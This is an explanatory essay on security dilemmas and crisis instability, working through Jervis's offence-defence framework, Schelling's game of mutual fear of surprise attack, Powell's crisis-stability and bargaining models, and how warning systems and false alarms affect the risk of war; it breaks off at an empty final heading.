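# Security dilemmas and crisis instability: how faster technology can shorten the time states have to decide

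## What are a security dilemma and an unstable crisis?

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. Suppose two neighbouring states fall into a dispute that neither wants to fight over. The first puts its bomber and missile crews on alert so that a surprise attack would not catch them unprepared. Intelligence officers in the second state see crews reporting for duty and aircraft taking on fuel, which they would also expect to see in the hours before an attack, so they recommend an alert of their own. When that alert begins, the first state's officers see similar signs. Both governments still prefer peace, but each now has more reason to fear an attack.

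Whether a crisis gets worse depends a good deal on how dangerous it is to wait. Leaders whose forces could survive an attack and hit back can wait and keep talking. Leaders whose forces would not survive may decide that striking first is safer, and they have to assume that their opponents are weighing the same choice. A crisis is unstable when striking first looks safer than waiting. Technology matters because it changes how long leaders have to decide. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that military AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis even when it isn't connected to nuclear weapons. Cold War theory partly explains when less time makes war more likely.

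### The dilemma, from Herz to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He started from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states to protect them. Groups in anarchy fear attack, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power. Herz thought the atomic stand-off of his day was an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

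The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time, in work that included *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). His version is bleaker than Herz's because, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would ever overcome their suspicion of one another.

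Weapons are the usual example of what starts the circle, but the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* also lists alliances and, as in the case above, alerts.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made the idea easier to apply to individual cases. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, while states seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever British ministers intended. The ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but they often overlooked that the British fleet already left German colonies and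 trade vulnerable.

To show how fear can spoil an outcome that everybody wants, Jervis borrowed Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Several hunters can trap a stag together and all eat well, or any one of them can run off after a rabbit, in which case the stag escapes. Each hunter ranks the possible results in the same order:

1. Everyone stays and traps the stag. (Both states disarm.)
2. He chases a rabbit while the others stay at their posts. (He alone is armed.)
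3. Everyone chases rabbits. (An arms race, with a high risk of war.)
4. He stays at his post while another runs. (He alone is disarmed.)

A hunter who trusts the others stays, but one who suspects that a companion may leave, or that a companion suspects him, has a reason to leave first. Jervis thought fear of the fourth result, staying while another hunter chases a rabbit, drives the security dilemma most strongly. A well-fed hunter can risk trusting his companions, but a starving one will probably chase the rabbit even if he trusts them and prefers venison.

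A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, so it has what Jervis called "a margin of time and error". He contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the Channel, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions and still stop it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by the time anyone's intentions were clear, so its leaders reacted early and to nearly everything, including revolutions in neighbouring states.

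### Offence, defence and the four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fortresses are clearly defensive, but tanks can lead an invasion or stop one. Even weapons that look purely defensive can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops. Jervis conceded that no definition cleanly separates offensive weapons from defensive ones, but argued that many weapons are still clearly one or the other.

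Put together, the two variables give four possible worlds, and Jervis supplied a nuclear version of each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only to keep what they have still behave like aggressors. *Nuclear version: vulnerable missiles aimed at similar missiles.* | A security dilemma, but a milder one; states can often find defence policies that suit both. *Nuclear version: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each.* |
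| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's purchases give warning. *Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side is good at hunting.* | Doubly stable. *Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side cannot reliably find.* |

Jervis thought that most of history looks like the top right-hand box, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. What leaders believe matters as much as what the weapons can do. The bombers and missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable enough to make a first strike tempting, and Jervis wrote that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had noticed this.

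The historical evidence is less tidy than the table. In a footnote to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser, who has done much to extend Jervis's theory, acknowledged James Fearon's finding that, across broad historical periods, the frequency of war runs counter to what the balance of offence and defence would predict. Rosato goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost always respond by competing. If that is right, we should not expect better technology to end great-power rivalry, but it is less clear that this tells us much about crises. Two great powers can compete for decades without ever reaching a point where attacking looks safer than waiting, so the temptation to strike first may vary greatly even when the rivalry is constant.

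### Frightened states and greedy ones

A government in a dispute has to guess what sort of adversary it faces. Jervis described the two main guesses in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare compare them as the spiral model and the deterrence model. In both models, a state adopts a policy wrongly expecting its adversary to comply, and the policy helps cause a war. The models differ in what the state got wrong.

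In the spiral model, the adversary is frightened. Threats and new weapons meant to make it behave confirm its fears, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, the adversary wants something and is testing whether anyone will stop it, so concessions meant to satisfy it suggest that it can safely demand more. The two models lead to opposite policies because reassurance calms a frightened state but emboldens a predatory one. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that deterrence is the standard prescription against a greedy state, but that against an insecure one "the solution is not so simple."

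Governments have made both mistakes. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the previous war. Jervis illustrates the opposite error with the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO could only be evidence of guilt.

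Even an open-minded government can fall into a spiral. Glaser, drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, notes that a little doubt is enough to cause one. When a government that knows it is harmless sees a neighbour arm, it may think there is some chance that the neighbour knows this too. Fear then no longer fully explains the neighbour's weapons, and greed seems more likely than before, even though the neighbour may in fact be terrified.

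Even a strategist who understood both models could recommend conflicting policies. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a book he co-wrote around 1961 that supported arms control and argued that each superpower should stay vulnerable to the other's retaliation. At about the same time, in a memo to President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, he advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk and treat the destruction of targets as incidental.

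Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, because the trouble comes from a predator that other states are right to fear. Glaser, who defines a greedy state as one that would expand for reasons other than security, replies that such a state can also be frightened. Restraint towards it gives up some military strength but also makes it less afraid, and the reduction in fear may outweigh the lost strength. One-sided concessions are certain to be a mistake only if the greedy state already feels secure. Trouble can also start when no state is greedy, because uncertainty about motives is enough.

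Glaser's most relevant point for a crisis, made in another footnote, is that two states would not be safe from each other even if each knew for certain that the other wanted only security. A state that wants only security might still go to war to get it. To escape the dilemma, each state would also have to know that the other does not fear it.

This seems a good answer to the claim that greed makes the dilemma disappear. It doesn't show how many wars fear has caused, though, and the Cold War is a doubtful example of a rivalry that fear created. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Introduction: The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

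### What makes a crisis unstable

Jervis split the advantage of the offence into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attack. The answer affects arms-race stability, meaning whether one side's build-up pushes the other into matching it. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike or to absorb the other side's blow. The answer affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first out of fear that the other is about to attack.

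Arms races and unstable crises can occur separately. If two rivals signed a treaty freezing their bomber fleets but left the bombers in the open, where each side could destroy the other's, there would be no arms race, but every crisis would be dangerous. Two rivals could also build up expensive submarine missile forces for prestige without giving either side a reason to shoot first.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* reports that no single definition of "strategic stability" ever took hold, though most versions rest on the idea that neither side should be able to eliminate the other's nuclear forces by attacking first. Crisis stability is narrower and easier to define. It depends on the first-strike advantage, which is the difference between the outcome a state expects if it strikes first and the outcome it expects if its enemy does. Schelling's model of mutual fear starts from the same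 difference. Vulnerable weapons increase this advantage only if they can be destroyed before launch. Jervis pointed out that a bomber that is easy to destroy on its runway creates a reason to strike quickly, while one that is only easy to shoot down on its way to the target does not.

Three terms describe the nuclear side of this:

- **Second-strike capability** means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. When both sides have it, Jervis argued, neither has an incentive to strike first in a crisis, even though neither can defend its cities.
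- **Counterforce** means attacks aimed at an enemy's weapons and command systems, especially its nuclear forces. A state that becomes good enough at it can take away the other side's second-strike capability.
- **Early warning** is the set of sensors, analysts and procedures that detect an attack and report it to leaders.

Fear can lead a state to launch a preemptive attack or a preventive war. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It starts a preventive war to stop a rival from growing stronger over months or years, when it does not think an attack is imminent. A few minutes more or less of warning can decide whether leaders preempt, but should hardly affect a decision to start a preventive war.

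The two can merge once leaders stop believing that peace will last. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also held that a government that thought war inevitable would not be foolish enough to let the enemy choose when it began. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis applied this reasoning to nuclear war: late in a deep conflict, statesmen might come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction.

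Small wars can also grow into larger ones, and Chernavskikh and Palayer classify this escalation by the state's intent. Escalation is deliberate when the state intends it, as when leaders who think a nuclear attack is coming choose to strike first. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launch that nobody in authority ordered. It is inadvertent when the state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. One example in the SIPRI paper is a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may be concerned only with the conventional war, but the victim may respond as if someone were trying to disable its nuclear deterrent.

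These categories blur in the case that worries people most, when leaders launch missiles because of a false alarm (a report of an attack that is not happening). They intend the launch, but it results from an earlier error in a sensor or in someone's reading of it. Whether anyone catches the error depends partly on how much time they have to check.

Jervis classed warning systems and hardened missile silos as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. But warning protects missiles only if leaders act before the attack lands, whereas a silo protects them without anyone having to make a decision. If the warning is false, acting on it starts the war. A government with a secure second-strike capability can, in principle, wait to find out whether the attack is real. Without that capability, it has to decide before the missiles are due to land.

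## When is it rational to strike first out of fear?

An armed householder goes downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, or expects him to shoot, and either man may fire to avoid being shot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two people who reason correctly and understand their situation. The paper is better known as a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, described Schelling's model as apparently the first published non-trivial application of game theory to international strategy.

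Schelling was looking for what he called a "multiplier". Wilson (2019) explains in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist. In Keynesian models, one person's spending is another's income, so a small change can build into a large one. Schelling thought fear might work the same way. A temptation to shoot that was too weak to move either man by itself might grow as each considered the other's fear, and then the other's fear of his fear.

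Schelling needed a model in which the burglar's and the householder's expectations depended on each other, so he gave up the obvious approach of listing separate probabilities. In that approach, P₁ is the chance that the burglar simply prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the householder does, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does, and so on. The total chance that he shoots is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, so three terms of 10 percent each bring it to 27 percent. The approach has no rule for deriving later terms from earlier ones, so each is a new guess, and the list ends when the guesser runs out of time or stamina.

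### The threshold

Schelling gave two players a choice between attacking and holding back, with these payoffs:

- If neither attacks, each gets 1.
- If both attack at once, each gets 0.
- If only one attacks, the attacker gets h and the victim gets −h.

He set h at 0.5 in his example, so even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. The first-strike advantage is h minus −h, or 2h.

Schelling then gave each player some chance, p, of attacking even though it should not. He did not specify the cause, which could be irrationality, a secret preference for war, or forces sent by mistake. He also assumed that both players know p, and that both will choose restraint if joint restraint is the best outcome for each of them.

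Suppose p is the same for each. If both choose restraint, there is a chance of (1 − p)² that peace actually holds, which is worth 1. Each player also has an equal chance of being the accidental attacker, which is worth h, and the accidental victim, which is worth −h, so these cancel out. Restraint is therefore worth (1 − p)². A player who chooses to attack while the other chooses restraint gets h, unless the other happens to attack as well, so attacking is worth (1 − p)h. Restraint is better as long as (1 − p)² is larger than (1 − p)h, and dividing both sides by (1 − p) leaves a very simple condition:

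**p < 1 − h**

With h = 0.5, the limit is a 50 percent chance of an irrational attack.

| Chance that each side attacks when it should not | Value of restraint | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A bigger first-strike advantage lowers the perceived risk of being attacked at which a player will strike first. At h = 0.9, a player will attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the other will.

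Surprisingly, mutual fear does not increase the danger below the limit. At p = 0.2, each player has good reason to worry about a 20 percent chance of attack and knows that the other is worried too. But each can also work out that 20 percent is too low to make the other attack on purpose, so the danger stays at 20 percent. Above the limit, the original danger is enough to justify an attack, so attack is certain even if neither player considers what the other is thinking.

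A small rise in one player's chance of irrational attack can sharply reduce both players' payoffs. Schelling worked through a case in which one player's chance stays at 0.2 while the other's rises. Just before the second chance reaches 0.5, restraint is worth 0.25 to the steadier player and 0.55 to the more erratic one. Just after, both attack and both get 0. The erratic player may attack even though it would prefer that neither did. When its chance of irrational attack is 0.8, it would still get more from joint restraint (0.46) than from surprising its opponent (0.40), but it attacks because it knows the steadier player will now attack in self-defence.

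When both chances are above the limit, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Strategists have often described nuclear deterrence as a prisoner's dilemma from the outset. Wilson points out that this would make war almost inevitable, which Schelling did not believe. Schelling's game starts closer to Rousseau's stag hunt and becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the players are dangerous enough.

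### When it pays to be bad at surprise

A footnote in Schelling's chapter shows that a player can be better off without the ability to launch a surprise attack, even if it would have used that ability only in self-defence. This result is useful for arms control. Suppose a steady player has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally and an erratic one has a 0.6 chance. The steady player does better by attacking, the erratic player foresees this, and both end up with 0. If the steady player could not achieve surprise, attacking would gain it nothing, while restraint would be worth 0.08. It would therefore hold back, the erratic player would know this, and both would avoid a deliberate war.

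Schelling extended the point to cases where surprise would be worth more than peace, so that h is greater than 1 and both sides would attack even without fear. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, its expected value falls to Qh, and restraint can hold while p, the chance of irrational attack, is below 1 − Qh. With h at 1.2, peace is impossible if surprise is certain to succeed, but if it works half the time, the players can tolerate any chance of irrational attack below 40 percent. A state might therefore gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the same vault, where one should buy the other a padlock if he can't afford his own.

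### How much depends on the assumptions?

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that players will choose joint restraint whenever it is best for both. A player who is sure that the other will attack should attack too, since 0 is better than −0.5. Mutual attack can therefore sustain itself even when p is zero, just as every hunter in the stag hunt will chase rabbits if he expects the others to. Schelling admitted that his assumption was doubtful where peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because somebody might abandon restraint to be safe.

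It is less clear that the bad solution explains any actual war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, credits James Fearon with suggesting that states might fight because they end up in the worse of two possible solutions. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless it also includes a reason they end up there when both states would prefer the other.

The threshold itself is more robust, because it is the same whether p reflects madness, accident or the other side's deliberate choice. A player should still hold back when p is below 1 − h and attack when it is above. But real governments don't know p. Two governments could each face a p below the threshold but believe it is above, and each would then attack, as the other had feared.

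### When fear does feed on itself

Schelling could produce the spiral he had first imagined by assuming that the burglar and the householder act out of nervousness. Suppose fear makes each man more likely to shoot, and each becomes more frightened as the other looks more likely to shoot. The householder's hand becomes less steady when he sees a small chance that the burglar will fire. The burglar notices and becomes more frightened too.

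How far fear raises the chance of shooting depends on how strongly each man reacts to the other. If, for illustration, each man's chance of shooting is 5 percent plus 80 percent of the chance he thinks the other will shoot, both chances rise from 5 percent to 9, then to about 12, and eventually settle at 25. If each adds 95 percent of the other's chance instead of 80, both rise to 100 percent.

Unlike in the first game, nobody here chooses a strategy. A calculating player who looks again at the burglar might change his mind, but it makes little sense for him to decide to shoot "somewhat more probably" than before. Schelling therefore called the theory of nervousness physiological rather than intellectual.

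Even if everyone in a government is calm, it may behave more like a nervous householder than a calculating one. Schelling imagined a state that decides by vote. Its members differ in how much danger they will accept before they vote to attack, and who turns up to vote is partly a matter of luck. As the danger grows, more members favour attacking, so the chance of a majority rises gradually. If the other state decides in the same way, each one's chance of attacking raises the other's. A fallible warning system can have the same effect on a single rational leader, and Schelling went on to develop this version.

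He noted that he had allowed for players who shoot when they shouldn't, but not for players who fail to shoot when they have good reason to, such as a burglar who has forgotten to load his gun. If each side knows that the other might fail to attack in this way, both are a little safer.

### Why a first-strike advantage need not cause a war

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games in which a crisis is completely stable even though there is an advantage in striking first. He started from the familiar worry that, if war seems likely enough, a nuclear first strike may look like the least of evils even though retaliation would be terrible. Powell argued that this reasoning focuses too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several factors that together determine whether a crisis is stable.

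In a variant of Schelling's game, the players take turns. Suppose first that neither player ever attacks irrationally. The player with the last turn holds back because it prefers peace and has nothing left to fear. The player before it knows this and also holds back, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Neither player therefore has a reason to attack, even though a surprise attack would bring an advantage at any turn.

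If each player has a 10 percent chance of attacking irrationally at every turn, the danger adds up, because a player has to consider all the turns its opponent has left. The total chance of an irrational attack is about 47 percent over six turns and about 52 percent over seven. If a player can accept a risk of up to 50 percent, it can wait when facing six more turns but should attack at once when facing seven, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The number of turns matters only because each adds a new risk. When Schelling held the total risk constant and divided it among more turns, the outcome did not change.

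A crisis that fails to meet one of Powell's conditions for complete stability has a possible source of instability. One condition is that there are only two nuclear powers. Powell relaxed this condition in *Stability and the lack of control* (2009) and found that a crisis among M powers is still completely stable as long as each would strike first only if it thought the probability of war was greater than (M − 1)/M.

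A rough argument helps explain the fraction. Suppose that war is certain, that exactly one of the M powers will start it, and that they all agree on how likely each is to be the one. For each power, there is some chance that another power will start the war. These M chances add up to M − 1, so they can't all be greater than (M − 1)/M. If every power needs a greater chance than that before it will strike, at least one of them has no reason to. The same argument then rules out another of the remaining powers, and so on until nobody is left to start the war.

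With three powers the fraction is two-thirds, and with nine, the number of nuclear-armed states today, it is eight-ninths. If we treat Schelling's 1 − h as the relevant threshold, three powers are sure of stability only when h is less than a third, and nine only when it is less than a ninth. More nuclear powers make the test harder to pass, but failing it only removes the guarantee of stability and doesn't mean that war will follow.

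Powell's model also assumes, as O'Neill notes, that each side has complete information about what the other wants and can do, which leaders in a real crisis seldom have. The result is also sensitive to the structure of the game and the values assigned to its outcomes. Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two richer versions of an escalation model and found that changing these could switch the solution from no preemption to preemption. It seems right to take Powell's work as proof that a first-strike advantage is not sufficient for war, but to be much more cautious about using it to declare any particular crisis safe.

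### What a first-strike advantage does to bargaining

Schelling's players can only attack or hold back, whereas states can also make offers. Since war destroys things both sides value, some settlement should usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that essentially two obstacles can keep rational leaders from reaching one. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer.

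A first-strike advantage creates an obstacle of the second sort. In Powell's model, two states dispute a territory worth 1, and war would destroy a fraction d of its value. Striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. Each state will accept a division only if its share is worth at least what it could expect from attacking first. The range of divisions that both would accept has a width of d − 2f(1 − d), so no such division exists when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d.

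Suppose that the two states are evenly matched and that war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value.

| Chance of winning if striking first / if struck first | Least that State 1 will accept | Most that State 2 will concede | Range of possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 55% / 45% | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| 60% / 40% | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| 65% / 35% | 52% | 48% | None |

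In the last row, each state wants more than half because it could expect to get more than half by attacking first. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, concludes that preemptive wars should be uncommon, because the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war. A smaller advantage can still help cause other kinds of war. A negotiator who aims for an even split can misjudge by ten points in the first row without leaving the range, but by only two in the third, which is very little room when the states are also unsure of each other's strength.

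Even in the last row, both states would prefer an even split to a war. Powell stresses this because the empty range is easy to misread as meaning that no acceptable deal exists. But each state would do better still by agreeing to the split and then attacking. A state that keeps bargaining gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its rival, which shifts power to the rival. Powell sees the same mechanism in preventive war, except that there the shift in power comes from economic growth or rearmament.

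Since f can't be larger than one half, no first-strike advantage can empty the range if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake. This result is not a reliable guide to nuclear war, because the loser in the model gets nothing but suffers no further harm, such as the loss of its cities. Leaders who strike first to limit the damage, as Jervis feared, may give little thought to who ends up with the territory.

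The model also treats each state as a single person. In another version, Powell divides one state into two factions and assumes that winning a war improves the governing faction's chance of staying in power. That faction may then choose war even though a settlement would be better for the country, because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise to compensate it for the power it would lose by settling.

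### The missing clock

Schelling's basic game covers whether to shoot but not when, as he noted himself. His players have as long as they need to calculate, and nobody has to decide before a radar track has been identified. Powell's bargaining game has successive rounds, but no state ever runs out of time to answer an offer. Some later work does deal with timing, including a model of O'Neill's own that he mentions, in which an attacker chooses when to strike and a defender has to decide whether to mobilise on uncertain warning.

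Still, the simple game suggests how speed could matter. A shortage of time could raise p, because people would have less chance to catch a mistake before acting on it. Faster forces could raise h by catching more of the enemy's weapons before they can be used, while quicker warning could lower h by making the enemy harder to surprise. Whether speed is dangerous on balance depends on which of these effects is larger, and we can't determine that from the game.

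Time also affects whether the two sides can learn each other's intentions. Schelling argued that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and below the threshold neither would have a reason to cheat. If they have only a second or two, they may not be able to talk long enough to learn that they were safe.

Political scientists have sorted nuclear crises by how much either side has to gain from using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The incentive for first use is stronger when one side's arsenal is small and vulnerable, or when a state plans to use nuclear weapons early to make up for a weak army. Leaders can control escalation better when they have a firm hold on their own weapons, know what the other side would treat as intolerable, and can communicate reliably. They have less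 control when conventional fighting is likely to involve nuclear forces.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have limited control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little incentive for nuclear first use** | *Stability-instability*: nuclear use is unlikely, so states feel freer to use conventional force. Example: China and India at Doklam, 2017. | *Brinkmanship*: the danger comes from events getting out of hand. Example: the Cuban missile crisis, 1962. |
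| **Strong incentive for nuclear first use** | *Staircase*: leaders may climb to nuclear use by deliberate steps. Example: India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999. | *Firestorm*: either kind of escalation can happen, perhaps with little fighting beforehand. Example: a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea. |

First-use incentives correspond loosely to h in Schelling's game, and poor control to p. At Kargil, in the disputed region of Kashmir, the incentive was strong because Pakistan had the weaker army and relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. But India knew roughly what would provoke Pakistan, and it forbade its aircraft to cross the line dividing Kashmir, although this meant heavier Indian casualties. The two armies' operations directors had a hotline, and the United States and other governments also carried messages.

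In brinkmanship, leaders raise p on purpose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes it as a contest in which each state reluctantly accepts a little more risk of losing control, hoping the other will back down first. A state's resolve is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will accept to win. Such contests happen only when both sides are unsure who is more resolute, because a state that knew it would eventually back down would do so at the start.

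Raising the risk of war works as a way of bargaining only while states can do so without making attack the safer choice. If first-strike advantages are small, two states can raise the risk a long way before a deliberate attack makes sense, and one of them will probably give in before then. If the advantages are large, a step that one government means as pressure may make attacking the safer choice for the other. A firestorm crisis combines large first-strike advantages with poor control, and it can move so fast that neither side has much chance to explain what it meant by a step.

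## How can a warning system make war more likely?

A warning system protects a state by alerting its leaders to an attack while they can still respond, but it can also alert them to an attack that isn't happening. In April 1958, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described this danger at a press conference in Moscow. Wilson recounts that Gromyko had read a news agency's claim that American bombers had set off on retaliatory missions several times because meteorites or birds looked like aircraft on radar. Gromyko asked his audience to imagine Soviet bombers taking off at the same moment. If the two fleets met over the Arctic, each would conclude that the other had attacked.

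In Schelling's first game, a calm, rational government had no way to become gradually more likely to attack without ever deciding to. False alarms provided one, and he built the second half of his chapter on them.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and set off retaliation for an attack that never happened. A government can make both mistakes rarer by spending more on equipment and training, but it still has to decide how much evidence to require before treating something as an attack. The less evidence it requires, the fewer attacks its crews will miss and the more false alarms they will raise.

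Schelling added this choice to his basic game. Let r be the chance that a state's warning system recognises a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and b the chance that the state attacks because of a false alarm. Let a be the chance that it attacks for some other bad reason, such as madness or a secret preference for war. The total chance that it attacks when it should not is then:

**p = a + b − ab**

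The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both causes are present. A successful surprise attack is still worth h, but it now succeeds only if the victim's warning system fails, so its expected value drops to (1 − r)h. When the two sides are alike, restraint is the better choice as long as:

**p < 1 − (1 − r)h**

With h at 0.5 and no warning system, the limit is 0.5, as in the basic game. It rises to 0.7 if r is 0.4 and to 0.9 if r is 0.8. Good warning therefore steadies a crisis, but a more sensitive system also produces more false alarms, which raise p. Increasing r from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the limit by 0.2, and that gain is lost if the extra false alarms add more than 0.2 to p.

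A crisis can meet this condition and still be very dangerous. If p is 0.3 on each side and the limit is 0.9, neither side has a reason to attack on purpose, but an unintended war will still start 51 percent of the time.

### Why each side makes its system too sensitive

Suppose two similar states each choose between a cautious setting and a sensitive one. In this example, all the numbers are invented. On the cautious setting, r is 0.4 and b is 0.01, while on the sensitive one, r is 0.8 and b is 0.03. If h is 0.5 and a is 0.1, Schelling's formula gives each state the following payoffs, where 1 is certain peace.

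| | Other side cautious | Other side sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **This side cautious** | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| **This side sensitive** | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Each state does slightly better with the sensitive setting, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 0.76 instead of the 0.79 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state chooses how sensitive to make its warning system, not whether to go to war. A state that makes its system more sensitive gets all the extra protection against surprise, but the other state suffers much of the harm from the extra false alarms. Schelling compared this to what economists call an external diseconomy. The standard example is smoke from a factory drifting over its neighbours.

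Schelling concluded that if both sides have the same *a*, and any agreement must give them identical warning systems, they do best with no warning systems at all, provided that peace remains stable without them. This follows from his assumption that the victim of a surprise attack loses exactly as much as the attacker gains. Averaged over two identical states, preventing surprise is then worth nothing, while every false alarm can start a war. A nuclear attack would probably harm the victim far more than it benefited the attacker, so this result is a poor argument for giving up warning systems. The weaker conclusion, that both sides would gain by being somewhat less sensitive than each would choose to be alone, doesn't depend on that assumption. Schelling also found that if one side has a smaller *a*, it may want some warning even if its more dangerous rival gets the same system.

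In one version of the model, each state also adjusts its settings in response to the other's, which can push both up. If one state becomes more likely to attack by mistake, the other has more reason to fear a surprise attack, so it requires less evidence before acting, which frightens the first state in turn. As with the nervous burglar and householder, the rise levels off only if these reactions are weak enough. If one state adds x points to its b for every point the other adds, and the other adds y points for every point the first adds, x times y must be less than 1.

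Schelling noticed an exception. A rival with a more sensitive warning system is also harder to surprise, so a state gains less from attacking it by accident and may lower its own b as a result.

Wilson points out that in the adjustment process, each government keeps assuming that the other will leave its setting unchanged, even though this proves wrong every time. This is a fair objection to the spiral. It weakens the argument for the dilemma less, because Schelling got the same outcome from a version in which each side chooses its setting once, knowing what the other's equipment can do but not how the other has set it.

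### Why agreeing to be less sensitive is hard

Inspectors could count a country's radars, but they couldn't see how long its commanders would wait to confirm a warning or what risks they would accept in an emergency, because nobody has made those decisions yet. A state that broke an agreement about them might give no sign of it until it started a war, when it would be too late for complaints or compensation. Negotiators would also find it awkward to admit that their own country's a is above zero. A complete ban on warning systems might be easier to check, but it fails where a surprise attack would be worth more than peace. Some warning is then necessary to prevent deliberate attack, even though it brings some false alarms.

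Schelling therefore looked to better equipment. The previous section described how a state might gain by paying for its enemy's alert system, because an enemy that is hard to surprise has less to fear. False alarms give the state another reason to pay, since it would be the target of any attack its enemy launched by mistake. In the example above, suppose that both sides use the sensitive setting and that better equipment cuts one side's false alarms from 3 percent to 1 percent without missing any more attacks. Both sides' payoffs rise from 0.76 to about 0.78. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling insisted that this sort of cooperation with a potential enemy is part of a national military policy, not a renunciation of one.

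Better equipment can also make things worse. Schelling warned that some innovations in warning are "perverse" because they lead both sides to accept more false alarms. If the sensitive setting in the example had a false-alarm chance of 5 percent instead of 3, neither state would want it. Both would stay cautious, with false alarms at 1 percent, and get 0.79. If engineers then cut the sensitive setting's rate to 3 percent, the equipment would be better on one setting and no worse on the other. But both states would switch to the sensitive setting, false alarms would rise from 1 percent to 3, and both payoffs would fall from 0.79 to 0.76. Neither state could escape by refusing the improvement alone, because it would then be the cautious state facing a sensitive one.

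A warning system carries an added risk when it is new. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American science advocacy group, noted that false alarms have historically been more common early in a system's operation. It was writing about China, whose military had begun to argue for early warning and for putting nuclear weapons on alert for the first time.

### Less time to check

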